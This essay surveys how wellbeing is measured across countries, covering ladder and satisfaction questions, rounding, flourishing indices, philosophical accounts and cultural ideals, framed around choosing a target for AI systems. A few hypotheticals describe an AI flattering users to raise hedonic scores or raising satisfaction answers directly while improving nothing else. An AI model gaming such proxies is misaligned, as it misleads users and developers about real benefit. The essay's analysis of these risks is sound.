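Many people choose only among 0, 5 and 10 rather than all eleven numbers, as if the choices were "bad", "middling" and "good". Barrington-Leigh studied this habit in Canada, Britain, Australia and the United States for *The econometrics of happiness* (2018), and found that people with less education were more likely to answer this way.

If people round to the nearest of these three numbers, everyone from 3 to 7 answers 5, and everyone at 8 or above answers 10. A woman whose life improves from 3 to 7 would still answer 5, but a further improvement to 8 would raise her answer to 10.

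In Egypt, 10 was the most common satisfaction answer among people at every step of the ladder, and 5 was the most common ladder answer among people at every level of satisfaction except 0. Fourteen percent answered 5 on the ladder and 10 on satisfaction, and the country's averages on the two questions were 2.7 points apart.

Egypt does not rank high on satisfaction in the World Values Survey, and its rank there is close to its rank on the Flourishing Study's ladder. This counts against a religious explanation for its higher satisfaction rank in the Flourishing Study. Devout people may feel that they should be fully satisfied with what God has given them and still think that a much better life is possible, but that should raise Egypt's satisfaction rank in both surveys.

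Rounding could produce the Egyptian pattern from a small difference between the questions. Someone who feels like a 7 on the ladder and an 8 on satisfaction would round to 5 and 10. Rounding less easily explains the answers in Kenya and Tanzania, where people were nearly half as likely to give opposite answers to the two questions as to give the same one. Among Tanzanians who put themselves on step 0 of the ladder, the most common satisfaction answer was 0, but nearly half as many said 10. A person would round to 0 and 10 only if they felt like a 2 or lower on one question and an 8 or higher on the other. Barrington-Leigh suspects that some people are answering almost at random, and recommends interviewing them about what they meant.

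Rounding by itself also seems to distort country averages very little. In *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?*, Barrington-Leigh (2026) fitted a model of rounding to ladder answers from about 300,000 people in 135 countries and estimated that about 14% of answers in the median country had been rounded to 0, 5 or 10. In Zambia, rounding moved 40% of the people in the 8-to-10 range to 10, while in Britain it moved practically none. Yet correcting for rounding changed the median country's average by only 0.03 points and barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.999), because rounding up to 10 and down to 0 mostly cancelled out.

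That result depends on the model, which assumes that people round to the nearest of the three numbers. The model wouldn't correct the answers of a Tanzanian who picks 0 or 10 for some other reason.

### The estimated effects agree

Economists usually care less about rankings than about what makes a difference to people's lives, such as how much less satisfied people are when they lose their jobs. Barrington-Leigh therefore estimated how 15 characteristics are associated with each of the two scores in each of the 22countries of the Flourishing Study. The characteristics include income, education, age, marriage, unemployment, exercise and attendance at religious services. This gave 330 pairs of estimates, each with one estimate for the ladder and one for satisfaction.

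The two questions mostly give similar estimates, even in Egypt. The only clear statistical conflict was in the estimated difference between men and women in Tanzania. On both questions, unemployment is associated with a drop in scores much larger than the gain from doubling one's income, and marriage and regular exercise are associated with higher scores in most countries. An earlier analysis of Gallup data also found that the two questions gave similar estimates.

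Two questions can give the same effect but different levels because an effect is a difference between people in the same country. Suppose employed people in a country average 5.6 on the ladder and 8.3 on satisfaction, and unemployed people average 4.9 and 7.6. Both groups average 2.7 points higher on satisfaction than on the ladder, but the gap between the groups is 0.7 on both questions. The 2.7 points cancel out when we subtract one group's average from the other's, as they would in a before-and-after comparison.

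This makes the estimates much more useful to an AI developer than the rankings are. A developer building a system that helps people find work in Cairo needs to know whether having a job makes Egyptians' lives better, not where Egypt ranks. The estimates from the two questions agree on this, but they aren't enough to show that jobs are the cause, because people who are doing well may also find jobs more easily.

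The agreement is also less impressive than 329 out of 330 sounds. The same people answered both questions in one sitting, so the comparison doesn't show that a different survey would give the same estimates. The statistical method pulls each country's estimates towards the international average for that question. This reduces noise, but it also brings the two estimates in each pair closer together when the questions have similar international averages.

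Two questions can also give matching estimates because they share an error. If a third of respondents answer both at random, a true gap of 0.9 points between married and single people will appear as 0.6 points on both questions.

Education is a more worrying case because it affects how people use the scale. Suppose the true rating for everyone in a town is 8. People who finished secondary school answer 8, while half of those who didn't round up to 10, so their average is 9. On both questions, finishing school would then appear to make people worse off by a point. In the Flourishing Study, education has a small or even negative association with both scores in many countries once other characteristics are taken into account. Some of that association may be real, but rounding could produce the same result, and a government that trusted the scores might spend less on schools.

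On both questions, a one-point difference can also represent a larger change in wellbeing in one country than in another. If unemployment lowers answers to both questions by two points in one country and one point in another, people in the first may suffer more from losing a job, or they may just spread their answers more widely.

### What people have in mind when they answer

The British experiment that linked the ladder question with wealth and power also tested which parts of its wording caused the link. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, randomly gave 1,581 adults different versions of the question. Some saw the original, while others saw it without the ladder, without both the ladder and the words "top" and "bottom", or with "happiest" or "most harmonious" life at the upper end. Everyone then described the ends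 of the scale in a few words.

Words about power and money made up 17.3% of what people wrote about the top of the original ladder. A typical answer was "Rich, Network connections, Privileged, Wealthy, Upper class". The share fell to about 11% when the question dropped the ladder, and to about 7% when it also dropped the words "top" and "bottom". It was lowest, at about 5%, when the question asked about the most harmonious life, which made people think more about family, friends and balance. Without the ladder, people still mentioned money, but they thought more of security and less of being rich.

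The researchers also asked people which number they would like to be at. Fewer than a third chose the top of the ladder, and the average preference was 8.4, compared with 8.9 without the ladder. This is odd, since the question defines 10 as the best possible life *for you*. An AI system that tried to get everyone to 10 would push most of these people past the number they said they wanted.

Most of the words people used about the ladder had nothing to do with power or money, and word counts are a crude guide to what people mean. The experiment also didn't test the usual life satisfaction question. Nilsson and colleagues think that question probably avoids some of the ladder's associations, but they mention earlier work in which people connected life satisfaction with wealth more than they connected harmony with wealth.

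People in poor countries might score lower on the ladder than on satisfaction partly because the ladder is linked with status. If the top step suggests being rich, a farmer with little money will place himself low even if he likes his life. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.8-point gap for African countries appeared even when both surveys used the satisfaction question.

People also differ in whose life they consider and over what period. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, gave each of about 3,000 American adults one of eight wellbeing questions, then asked how they had arrived at their answer. On average, people thought mostly about the present, but also about their past and future. They gave most weight to themselves, then to their immediate family, and less to everyone else. People given the ladder question focused more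 on themselves than those asked about satisfaction or happiness.

When answering, women and unemployed people focused more on the present and on their family, while men and people with jobs gave more weight to their whole lives and to people beyond the family. So a man who loses his job may change his answer partly because his life is worse and partly because he now thinks more about the present. When the researchers accounted for how much weight people gave to themselves and to others, some of the usual estimates changed, including those economists use to put a price on unemployment.

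People may not know how they arrived at a number, and the survey covered only Americans. Still, the weights people reported for different parts of life correlated with trade-offs that some of the same researchers had earlier estimated from hypothetical choices, so people probably didn't just make up the weights afterwards. If men and women in one country have somewhat different groups of people in mind when they answer, it would be surprising if Americans and Bangladeshis all had the same group in mind.

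In the same study, replacing "personal" with "family" wellbeing in a question made people give far more weight to their families. A developer who wants to know how one user is doing right now could ask about "overall personal well-being", which came closest to measuring that, but would need a different question to learn how households are doing.

### High satisfaction with very little money

In Gallup's data, rich countries score higher than poor ones. No country with an income below $4,500 per person averaged above 5.5 on the ladder in the 2022 World Happiness Report, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. An AI that learned from these figures might conclude that people need a lot of money to live well.

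For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people at 19 places where most families live from farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and many identify as Indigenous. Only 64% of households received any cash during the study. Average satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, ranging from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala. At an income of $1,000 a year, the trend across Gallup's countries predicts a score of about 4, while the trend across these communities predicts about 7.

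Part of that difference comes from the question, since Gallup's figures are for the ladder and these are for satisfaction. But the World Values Survey also measures satisfaction, and in its latest round, national averages had no significant relationship with income. Galbraith and colleagues also found that the survey's averages were a full point higher than Gallup's for the same countries. The link between national wealth and wellbeing therefore depends a good deal on the survey used.

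The researchers worked with local partners, tested the wording in each place, and tried to make sure people understood the scale. In some places they explained the ends of the scale or had people point to a position on a line. In four places they also gave examples of good and bad things in life, and satisfaction there averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 elsewhere. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a comparison of only 19 places could easily miss a large effect of the examples.

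Some results are hard to take at face value. In Kumbungu, Ghana, 174 people averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is possible only if almost everyone answered 5 or 6. Their households differed widely in what they owned, and presumably some people were ill or grieving. It seems more likely that something about the scale or the interviews made the answers so similar than that everyone's life was going equally well.

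Other studies of similar communities had mixed results. *Happy without money* reports high wellbeing in societies that make little use of money, in two countries. Three different measures gave consistent results, so a quirk of the satisfaction question is a less likely explanation. But in *Happy just because*, people in three Indigenous societies rated their satisfaction only slightly above neutral. Together, the studies make it hard to argue that people need a high income to be satisfied with their lives, but they don't support ranking a village in Guatemala above Denmark.

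### How much of the difference is cultural?

In *Comparing Happiness across the World*, a 2015 OECD paper, Exton, Smith and Vandendriessche tried to estimate how much culture contributes to the differences between countries. They used Gallup data from over 150 countries and territories to predict people's answers from their social and economic circumstances. Then they tested whether cultural values, a generally positive or negative outlook, or the experiences of migrants could account for what remained unexplained in each country.

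They concluded that culture may explain about 20% of the differences between countries that circumstances leave unexplained. This is much less than 20% of all the differences. If circumstances explained 80% of them, for example, culture would account for a fifth of the remaining 20%, or 4% of the total.

Migrants offer a way to check this, because people from different cultures live under the same government and in the same economy. Hajdu and Hajdu, in *The Impact of Culture on Well-Being*, analysed European survey data and found that immigrants in the same country were more satisfied if they came from a country with high satisfaction. Culture seems to matter to some extent, but this finding doesn't tell us whether it improves the immigrants' lives or only raises their scores. A Dane in Spain may have brought a trusting attitude that makes her life easier, or just a habit of answering 8.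 The OECD's 20% also combines both effects, although a developer would want to keep the effect on people's lives and remove the effect on how they answer.

The estimate could also be too low. If habits of answering differ between rich and poor countries, an analysis like the OECD's will attribute some of their effect to income. The estimate also relies on Gallup data, in which income and wellbeing are closely correlated. With the latest World Values averages, income would explain much less, so culture or error could explain more.

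An earlier OECD paper, *Exploring Determinants of Subjective Wellbeing in OECD Countries*, did use the World Values Survey and also found that culture wasn't a major cause of differences in life satisfaction. But OECD members are mostly rich, and the World Values and Gallup averages are similar for countries with incomes above about $25,000 per person. The large gaps between the two surveys are in poorer countries, which the paper mostly left out.

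## Should the score count pleasure, satisfaction or living well?

A score could be comparable across countries and still count the wrong thing. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists say it is pleasure, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists say it is having certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, whether one wants them or not. Psychologists give their questionnaires similar names, but the questionnaires don't closely match the philosophical accounts.

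### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham treated pleasure as the only thing good in itself and pain as the only thing bad in itself. Pleasure here covers any feeling that is good to have, from the comfort of a hot bath to pride in one's children. This view, called hedonism, is attractive as a basis for a worldwide objective because pain seems bad for a person in Lagos for the same reason it is bad for a person in Oslo. Friendship or success would also seem rather pointless if nobody ever enjoyed them.

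The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they choose. A woman inside it would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. If only feelings matter, she should plug in for life. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. A chatbot that convinces a lonely man that it loves him is a mild version of the machine.

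People may refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, close to half preferred to stay. This weakens Nozick's objection but doesn't remove it, because the others were willing to give up everything familiar for a reality they knew nothing about. That is hard to explain if only feelings matter to them.

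Desire theorists explain more simply why someone would refuse the machine. She wants a real friend, and the machine doesn't give her one. Their account leaves a lot of room for differences between people and cultures. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a gifted man who enjoys nothing except counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass is good for him if it is really what he wants.

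But satisfying a desire doesn't always seem to benefit the person who has it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined someone who offers to improve your life by addicting you to a drug. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection and get one, but it would bring you no pleasure. This would satisfy thousands more of your desires while hardly improving your life. A company could do something similar by giving people an urge to check an app and then satisfying it many times a day. Parfit considered counting only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, which helps, since few people would choose a life of addiction.

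Even these preferences can adapt to bad circumstances. Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen didn't think the widows were healthier. He argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to expect little and not to complain. An AI that gave such a widow what she asked for might therefore give her almost nothing.

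A desire theorist can reply that the score should count what a person would want if she were well informed and free. That seems sensible, but an AI would then have to guess what she would want in a life she has never had, and its guess might reflect its developers' views more than hers. Some desires that people form by adapting to their circumstances also deserve respect. If a runner loses a leg and comes to love chess, few people would say that her new desire doesn't count.

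Objective-list theorists don't have to guess what the widow would want, because they think health and friendship are good for her even if she has stopped wanting them. But they have to say that Rawls's grass counter would be better off with friends and books that he doesn't care about. Peter Railton (1986) called this sort of view "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", because he thought that what is good for a person should be able to engage them.

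Someone also has to decide what goes on the list. In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) distinguish lists of virtue, friendship and creativity from lists of wealth, beauty, fame and having children. They trace the second kind to sources as different as Homer and ancient Chinese Yangism.

Martha Nussbaum tries to avoid imposing goods on people by listing what they should be *able* to do. Her *Women and Human Development* (2000) gives ten such capabilities, including health, play and affiliation. Someone who is fasting has the capability to eat, unlike someone who is starving, though both go without food. Focusing on capabilities answers much of the charge of paternalism, but it makes measurement harder because a survey would have to cover options that people have never taken.

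Margolis and colleagues treat life satisfaction as a separate account of wellbeing, on which a life goes well if the person is authentically satisfied with it as a whole. Their examples are a self-flagellating monk who is completely satisfied with his painful life and a beloved creative genius who is miserable because she falls short of what she thinks she could achieve. A hedonist would pity both, but an objective-list theorist might envy the genius.

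### What the questionnaires count

Psychologists use "hedonic" more broadly than philosophers do. The narrowest hedonic measure is affect balance, which is how often people have pleasant feelings minus how often they have unpleasant ones. The psychologist Ed Diener's influential model of subjective wellbeing adds life satisfaction, so a high score could reflect pleasure or the kind of satisfaction the monk has.

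"Eudaimonic" comes from Aristotle, who thought that living well meant exercising virtue over a complete life. Psychologists' measures of eudaimonic wellbeing usually don't assess virtue. A confident but dishonest person could score well on all six components of Carol Ryff's Psychological Well-Being Scale: self-acceptance, good relationships, personal growth, purpose, autonomy and environmental mastery (feeling able to manage everyday life).

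Wellbeing researchers often treat Martin Seligman's five-component PERMA model as a broader rival to Diener's. *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)* (Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan, 2025) summarises the contents of these models. The table compares them with Harvard's Secure Flourishing Index, a set of twelve questions developed by Tyler VanderWeele.

| Component | Diener | Ryff | PERMA | Harvard |
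|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feelings | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | Yes | | | Yes |
| Relationships | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning or purpose | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mastery or accomplishment | | Yes | Yes | |
| Personal growth | | Yes | | |
| Autonomy | | Yes | | |
| Self-acceptance | | Yes | | |
| Engagement | | | Yes | |
| Character | | | | Yes |
| Physical health | | | | Yes |
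| Financial security | | | | Yes |

No component appears in all four. Physical health is the most surprising gap, since people tend to regard it as among the most important parts of a good life. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019) notes that psychologists often treat health as a result of wellbeing rather than part of it. That is reasonable when studying whether cheerful people live longer, but riskier when setting a target for AI. Suppose an assistant persuades a retired man to replace his daily walk with an online chess club. His PERMA score rises because his engagement, accomplishment and relationships improve, even though his heart health declines.

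Ryff's version of autonomy is close to nonconformity, with statements such as "My decisions are not usually influenced by what everyone else is doing". Disabato and colleagues leave autonomy out of their own list of examples because it may not be a good thing outside Western cultures. They also cite reviews that found 99 wellbeing measures and, separately, 63 elements that researchers had counted as eudaimonia.

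All four instruments measure how life seems to the person living it, even when they cover goods that belong on an objective list. Harvard's relationship questions are about whether people are content with their relationships, so a contented hermit with no friends can answer 10. Margolis and colleagues make a similar criticism of Ryff's scale, which includes statements about mood, such as "The demands of everyday life often get me down". A woman in Nozick's machine could get full marks on every questionnaire in the table, because she would believe that she had close friends and excellent health and had written a great novel.

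### One kind of wellbeing or two?

In 2008, the psychologists Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King argued against dividing happiness sharply into hedonic and eudaimonic kinds. They said that researchers defined eudaimonia in too many ways, that people who scored high on one kind usually scored high on the other, and that calling one kind deeper encourages snobbery. The first objection still applies. Maddux, in *Are There Different Types of Subjective Well-Being?*, mentions a count of at least 11 definitions of eudaimonic wellbeing.

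The psychologists Richard Ryan and Veronika Huta were among those who replied. In *Wellness as healthy functioning or wellness as happiness*, they say that they like and use measures of subjective wellbeing, but object to reducing wellbeing to what those measures capture. They think eudaimonic ideas help researchers ask which goals and ways of living make people well. This is a good defence of eudaimonia as a concept, but it doesn't show that the questionnaires measure two different things.

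In 2016, Disabato, Kashdan and three co-workers compared two models of wellbeing, using answers from 7,617 people in many countries. One model explained all the answers with a single underlying kind of wellbeing, and the other used two. The latent correlation between the two kinds, which allows for random error in the answers, was .96. The one-factor model fit well, with a comparative fit index of .963. The two-factor model fit slightly better, but the two factors' correlations with other characteristics differed by only .07 on average.

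PERMA doesn't seem to add much to subjective wellbeing either. Goodman, Disabato and colleagues gave 517 adults questionnaires on both and found a latent correlation of .98 between the two (*Measuring well-being*, 2017). In the other studies that Disabato and colleagues review, correlations between types of wellbeing are .62 or higher.

These very high figures depend partly on the statistical method. The usual model allows each set of answers to reflect only one kind of wellbeing, but self-acceptance probably reflects both satisfaction and growth. Leaving out one of those links raises the estimated correlation between the two kinds of wellbeing. Mohsen Joshanloo used a method that allows both links and found correlations of only .30 to .60 between subjective, psychological and social wellbeing. He and his colleagues have found the same structure in five countries. His results support a division,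 but not quite the one eudaimonic researchers had drawn, because self-acceptance and mastery were closer to subjective wellbeing than to the rest of Ryff's components.

High correlations can also come from how people describe themselves. *Homo Hedonimus* (2022), on the blog Replication Index, discusses evaluative bias, a general tendency to describe oneself favourably or unfavourably, which makes different scores look more alike than they are. Someone who likes to make a good impression may claim both cheerfulness and purpose.

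The choice of questionnaire matters too. Margolis and colleagues gave 1,213 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, a separate measure for each philosophical account of wellbeing. To measure desire fulfilment, they asked people to name the six things they most wanted in life and rate the extent to which they had each one. Their eudaimonia scale focused more on achievements than Ryff's does, for example on whether people had realised their creative, artistic, intellectual or athletic potential. They also used a "Rich and Sexy" scale, which covers money, beauty, sex and status.

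| Compared with | Pleasure | Life satisfaction | Desire fulfilment | Eudaimonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | .79 | | | |
| Desire fulfilment | .71 | .77 | | |
| Eudaimonia | .62 | .72 | .66 | |
| Rich and Sexy | .50 | .54 | .58 | .56 |

These correlations also allow for random error, and none is close to 1. Ryff's scale correlated with pleasure at .76, and the eudaimonia scale about achievements at .62. Scores on "hedonic" and "eudaimonic" scales probably agree partly because both scales include questions about feeling good. Margolis and colleagues still relied on people's own ratings of their achievements, so the real gap could be wider.

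### Why a high correlation isn't enough

If two measures of wellbeing correlate at .96, a researcher studying whether married people tend to be better off could probably use either. An AI developer couldn't safely choose a target this way, because the correlation describes how people differ now and may not hold when a system deliberately changes people.

In most towns, people with large kitchens also have large gardens, because both cost money. A builder paid to enlarge kitchens could still extend them over the gardens.

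We can write a person's hedonic score as *H* = *C* + *u* and their eudaimonic score as *E* = *C* + *v*, where *C* is whatever the two share, perhaps health, money or a cheerful temperament, and *u* and *v* are the parts unique to each score. If *C*, *u* and *v* are independent and have variances of 0.96, 0.04 and 0.04, *H* and *E* correlate at .96. An AI that improves someone's health raises *C*, and so raises both scores. But an AI that flatters people might add one point to *u*, which would raise their hedonic scores by one standard deviation and leave their eudaimonic scores unchanged.

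A survey would probably not reveal this problem. The standard deviation of *u* is only 0.2, so before the AI was introduced, a person whose *u* is a whole point above average would be extremely rare. The correlation of .96 is also for scores without random error. If both questionnaires have a reliability of .85, people's actual scores correlate at about .82, and a developer would have to train on those scores.

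Even existing differences between people give some reason for caution. In the study by Margolis and colleagues, open-mindedness had a correlation of .45 with eudaimonia but only .07 with life satisfaction. A developer who chose traits to encourage by their correlation with life satisfaction would probably pass over open-mindedness, while one who used the eudaimonia scale would find it about as strongly related as conscientiousness (.47). These correlations don't prove that open-mindedness makes a life better on one account and not the other.

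### Which countries come out ahead?

The choice of measure also changes which countries seem to be doing well. *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025) reports that Sweden ranks second of 22 countries on people's overall evaluation of their lives, but 19th on meaning. Richer countries tend to report more financial security and higher life evaluations, while many middle-income countries report more meaning, better relationships and more helpful character. An AI company might therefore conclude that other countries should become more like Sweden, or that Sweden should become more like them, depending on whether it used life evaluations or meaning.

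Including or excluding just two questions can change a country's rank substantially. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) calculate Harvard's index both with and without its two questions about financial worries, because they don't take a position on whether money is part of flourishing or only a means to it. Indonesia ranks first and Japan last either way, but adding the money questions moves India from 12th to 19th, Brazil from 9th to 15th and Sweden from 18th to 13th.

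VanderWeele suggests that Western countries may have sacrificed too much for economic growth. This could be true, but the wording of the questions might explain part of the pattern. Both relationship questions and one of the two on meaning ask people how strongly they agree with a favourable statement, such as "I understand my purpose in life", and the character questions ask how true such a statement is of them. The life satisfaction question isn't worded this way, so if people in middle-income countries agree with statements more readily, those countries would appear to do especially well in the areas where rich countries lag.

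The measure may also affect which age groups seem to need help. Earlier research, mostly on life satisfaction, often found that people were worst off in middle age. On Harvard's index, people aged 18 to 24 are often the worst off, including in Brazil, Germany and the United States, though flourishing falls with age in Poland and Tanzania. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the measure and how much from young people's lives getting worse since the earlier studies.

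Life satisfaction could still be a decent stand-in for the other parts of wellbeing if it rose and fell with them. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) tested this in the same 22 countries in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*. Life satisfaction correlated more strongly with flourishing than the ladder question did in every country. On average, it correlated at .71 with happiness and .52 with meaning, but only .34 with financial stability and .30 with character.

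The averages hide large differences between countries. The typical correlation between life satisfaction and the other eleven questions was .72 in Hong Kong and .24 in Kenya, so a person's life satisfaction score predicts their other answers fairly well in Hong Kong and very poorly in Kenya. Satisfaction, health and friendship may really be less closely connected in Kenyans' lives. Or more of their answers may be noise, which would fit the contradictory answers many of them gave to the ladder and satisfaction questions.

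### How the parts of flourishing go together

Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, looked more closely at these connections among all 202,898 participants. For each pair of Harvard's twelve questions, they estimated a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for the other ten answers. Of the 66 pairs, 51 had a clear positive link, and none had a clear negative link in any country. This is some evidence that people don't usually have to give up one part of flourishing to get another.

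Some links disappeared once the other answers were taken into account. Life satisfaction and a sense of purpose had an ordinary correlation of .41 but no direct link, though both were linked to the feeling that one's activities are worthwhile. Zambelli and colleagues suggest that understanding one's purpose is associated with satisfaction only when it leads to worthwhile activity. A simpler explanation is that the question about worthwhile activities overlaps with the other two. Neither question about character had a direct link to life satisfaction.

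The strength of the links varied a lot between countries, and a model with a separate network for each country fit better than one with a single shared network. Mental health and happiness had a partial correlation of .36 in Australia, .03 in Tanzania and zero in Nigeria. These differences could reflect how people live, but people in different countries may also understand a question about "overall mental health" differently.

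Happiness and life satisfaction had the strongest connections overall. The partial correlations for happiness added up to 1.02, compared with 0.69 for physical health and 0.53 for being able to give up some happiness now for more later. Zambelli and colleagues think well-connected parts of the network might be "leverage points" for improving the others, though they warn against drawing causal conclusions from a single round of answers.

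That warning seems especially important for life satisfaction. Life satisfaction may be well connected because people take the other parts of their lives into account when they answer, much as a pupil's average mark reflects her marks in every subject. If so, an AI that improves someone's health or friendships would probably raise their satisfaction, but an AI that raised the satisfaction answer directly might improve nothing else, just as a teacher who raises the average on paper hasn't taught the pupil anything.

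### Comfort now, growth later

Inés moves from Lima to Hamburg to work in an office where everyone speaks Spanish. She dreads speaking German, so she asks an AI assistant to deal with her landlord, doctor and neighbours for her. The assistant could make every call and translate every conversation, or it could help her rehearse so that she can make the calls herself. Making the calls herself would be embarrassing for months but would teach her German.

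Suppose that with the translator Inés's mood averages 7 out of 10 every month, and with the coach it averages 5 for the first six months and 7.2 after that. Adding up the monthly scores over two years gives 168 points with the translator and about 160 with the coach, so a hedonist would choose the translator. After the first six months, the coach gains only 0.2 points a month on the translator, so its total takes five and a half years to catch up. If Inés stays in Hamburg for ten years, a hedonist would choose the coach.

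For a desire theorist, the answer depends on why she moved. If she is on a two-year posting and has no interest in German, the translator gives her what she wants. If she hopes to make a home in Hamburg, her wish to avoid an awkward call conflicts with a wish that matters more to her, and the coach serves her better. She did ask for the translator, but people often ask for help with an immediate problem without mentioning their larger goals.

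She might be equally satisfied with her life either way. With the translator she could get used to a small circle of Spanish-speaking friends and rate her life at 7, and with the coach she might make German friends, raise her standards and also rate it at 7. Someone who counts only *authentic* satisfaction would have to ask whether she would still give the first rating if she knew what she was missing.

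Most objective-list theorists would favour the coach, because growth and knowledge are good for Inés even if she doesn't care about them. But many of their lists also include autonomy, and an assistant that insists on teaching her German is overruling her. If she would use the time she saves to paint, the translator might even leave her with more growth overall.

The questionnaires would divide along different lines. Affect balance would favour the translator for at least the first six months. Ryff's scale would probably favour the coach eventually, because it measures both growth and mastery. PERMA doesn't measure growth, but Inés would lose some of her accomplishment score with the translator. Harvard's Flourishing Index has no questions about growth or accomplishment. Her lack of German would lower her score mainly if it made her lonelier, less healthy or less sure of her purpose, or if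 it reduced her ability to "give up some happiness now for greater happiness later".

The timing of the survey could matter as much as its contents. In *Pursuing Pleasure or Virtue* (Huta and Ryan, 2010), pursuing pleasure and comfort was more closely linked to good moods and feeling carefree than trying to develop or use the best in oneself. In the paper's one experiment, people who added pleasurable activities gained more wellbeing at first, but those who added activities that developed or used the best in themselves had gained more three months later. A company that surveyed Inés after a week would therefore probably choose the translator, even with a questionnaire that measures growth, because she would have had little time to grow.

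## Do cultures differ about the good life, and would that rule out one account of wellbeing?

Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists disagree about what makes a life go well, but they usually think their own account holds for everyone. Cultural psychologists have found that people in different countries describe the ideal life differently, which might make any universal account look like one culture's opinion. Whether it does depends on how large the differences are and whether they concern what wellbeing is or only what people believe about it.

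### How much happiness do people want?

If people want as much happiness as they can get, an AI that maximised it would at least be pursuing something they want. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, argue that this wish is typical mainly of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They reanalysed two large surveys about ideal life satisfaction, with data from 61 countries. According to Science in Poland's *Not everyone wants to be ‘happy’, study finds*, 86% of respondents in Germany and 84% in Iceland put the ideal at "very happy" or above. In Japan, Ghana, Bhutan, Nigeria and Pakistan, at least 70% put it lower.

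In *Family First*, a related study by many of the same researchers, Krys, Yeung and colleagues surveyed 12,819 people in 49 countries, about 83% of them students. Participants rated how strongly "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with each of the five statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The average rating was 5.3 in Japan and 7.9 in Germany.

That is a big gap, but someone might think that a perfect person is modest, or never quite satisfied, and still want to be very satisfied themselves. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people described what they wanted or what they thought one ought to be like. Students in Japan also use the ends of rating scales less than students in many other countries, which could lower the ideals they report as well as their ratings of their own lives. And the pattern has exceptions. The average was 5.5 in Australia and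 5.6 in Poland, below Pakistan's 5.9, although Australia fits the WEIRD description very well.

A more direct method is to ask people what they would choose for themselves. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine places and then 6,239 people in 27 nations. Participants chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 to 100, as well as their ideal IQ and lifespan.

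Most people everywhere wanted less than the maximum. In the first study, fewer than one in ten chose 100 for happiness, which meant never being sad, while more than a third chose 100 for health. The average ideal IQ was about 123. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and it rose to only 120 if people could take a pill for eternal youth.

The researchers expected, and found, lower ideals in "holistic" cultures, where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has encouraged people to see good and bad as connected and always changing. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, ideals for oneself averaged 74 in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan and 80 in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would have a higher ideal than a random person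 from the second about 39% of the time. When people described an ideal society instead, the two groups gave about the same answers.

The two lines of research don't fully agree. Germany was near the top on ideal life satisfaction, but in the 27-nation study Germans' ideals for themselves averaged 72, about the same as in Japan (71) and far below Mexico (84). Brazil, Indonesia and the Philippines were slightly above the United States. Both results may be correct, since the questions covered different things, but together they make it hard to divide the world into Western maximisers and everyone else.

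### Whose happiness?

Participants in the 49-country study also rated how satisfied an ideal person's *family* would be. Subtracting one rating from the other removes any habit of giving high or low numbers that affects both ratings equally. The family rating was higher in 48 of the 49 countries, and in the exception, Ghana, the difference was very close to zero. The average difference was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the largest was 0.48, in Taiwan.

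Differences between countries accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much people put their family first. Individualism didn't predict this preference, and Americans and Canadians put their families first too. The preference was somewhat stronger where people have less freedom to choose and leave relationships (a correlation of −.45 across 22 countries), but this evidence is weak because only three of the thirty such correlations tested were statistically significant. For an AI developer, it matters more that the preference hardly varies, because a score that counts only the user's own satisfaction leaves out family, which people in nearly every country rank slightly higher.

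Psychologists in Japan developed the Interdependent Happiness Scale to measure a kind of personal happiness that depends on other people. Its nine statements are about getting on well with others, being free of worries and doing about as well as the people around you. On an American questionnaire, the Subjective Happiness Scale, people instead rate whether they are more or less happy than their peers. Suppose Kenji gets a promotion that his two closest friends also wanted. He may now be happier than they are, which would raise his score on the American scale, but he may no longer feel that they are doing as well as he is, which would lower his score on the Japanese one.

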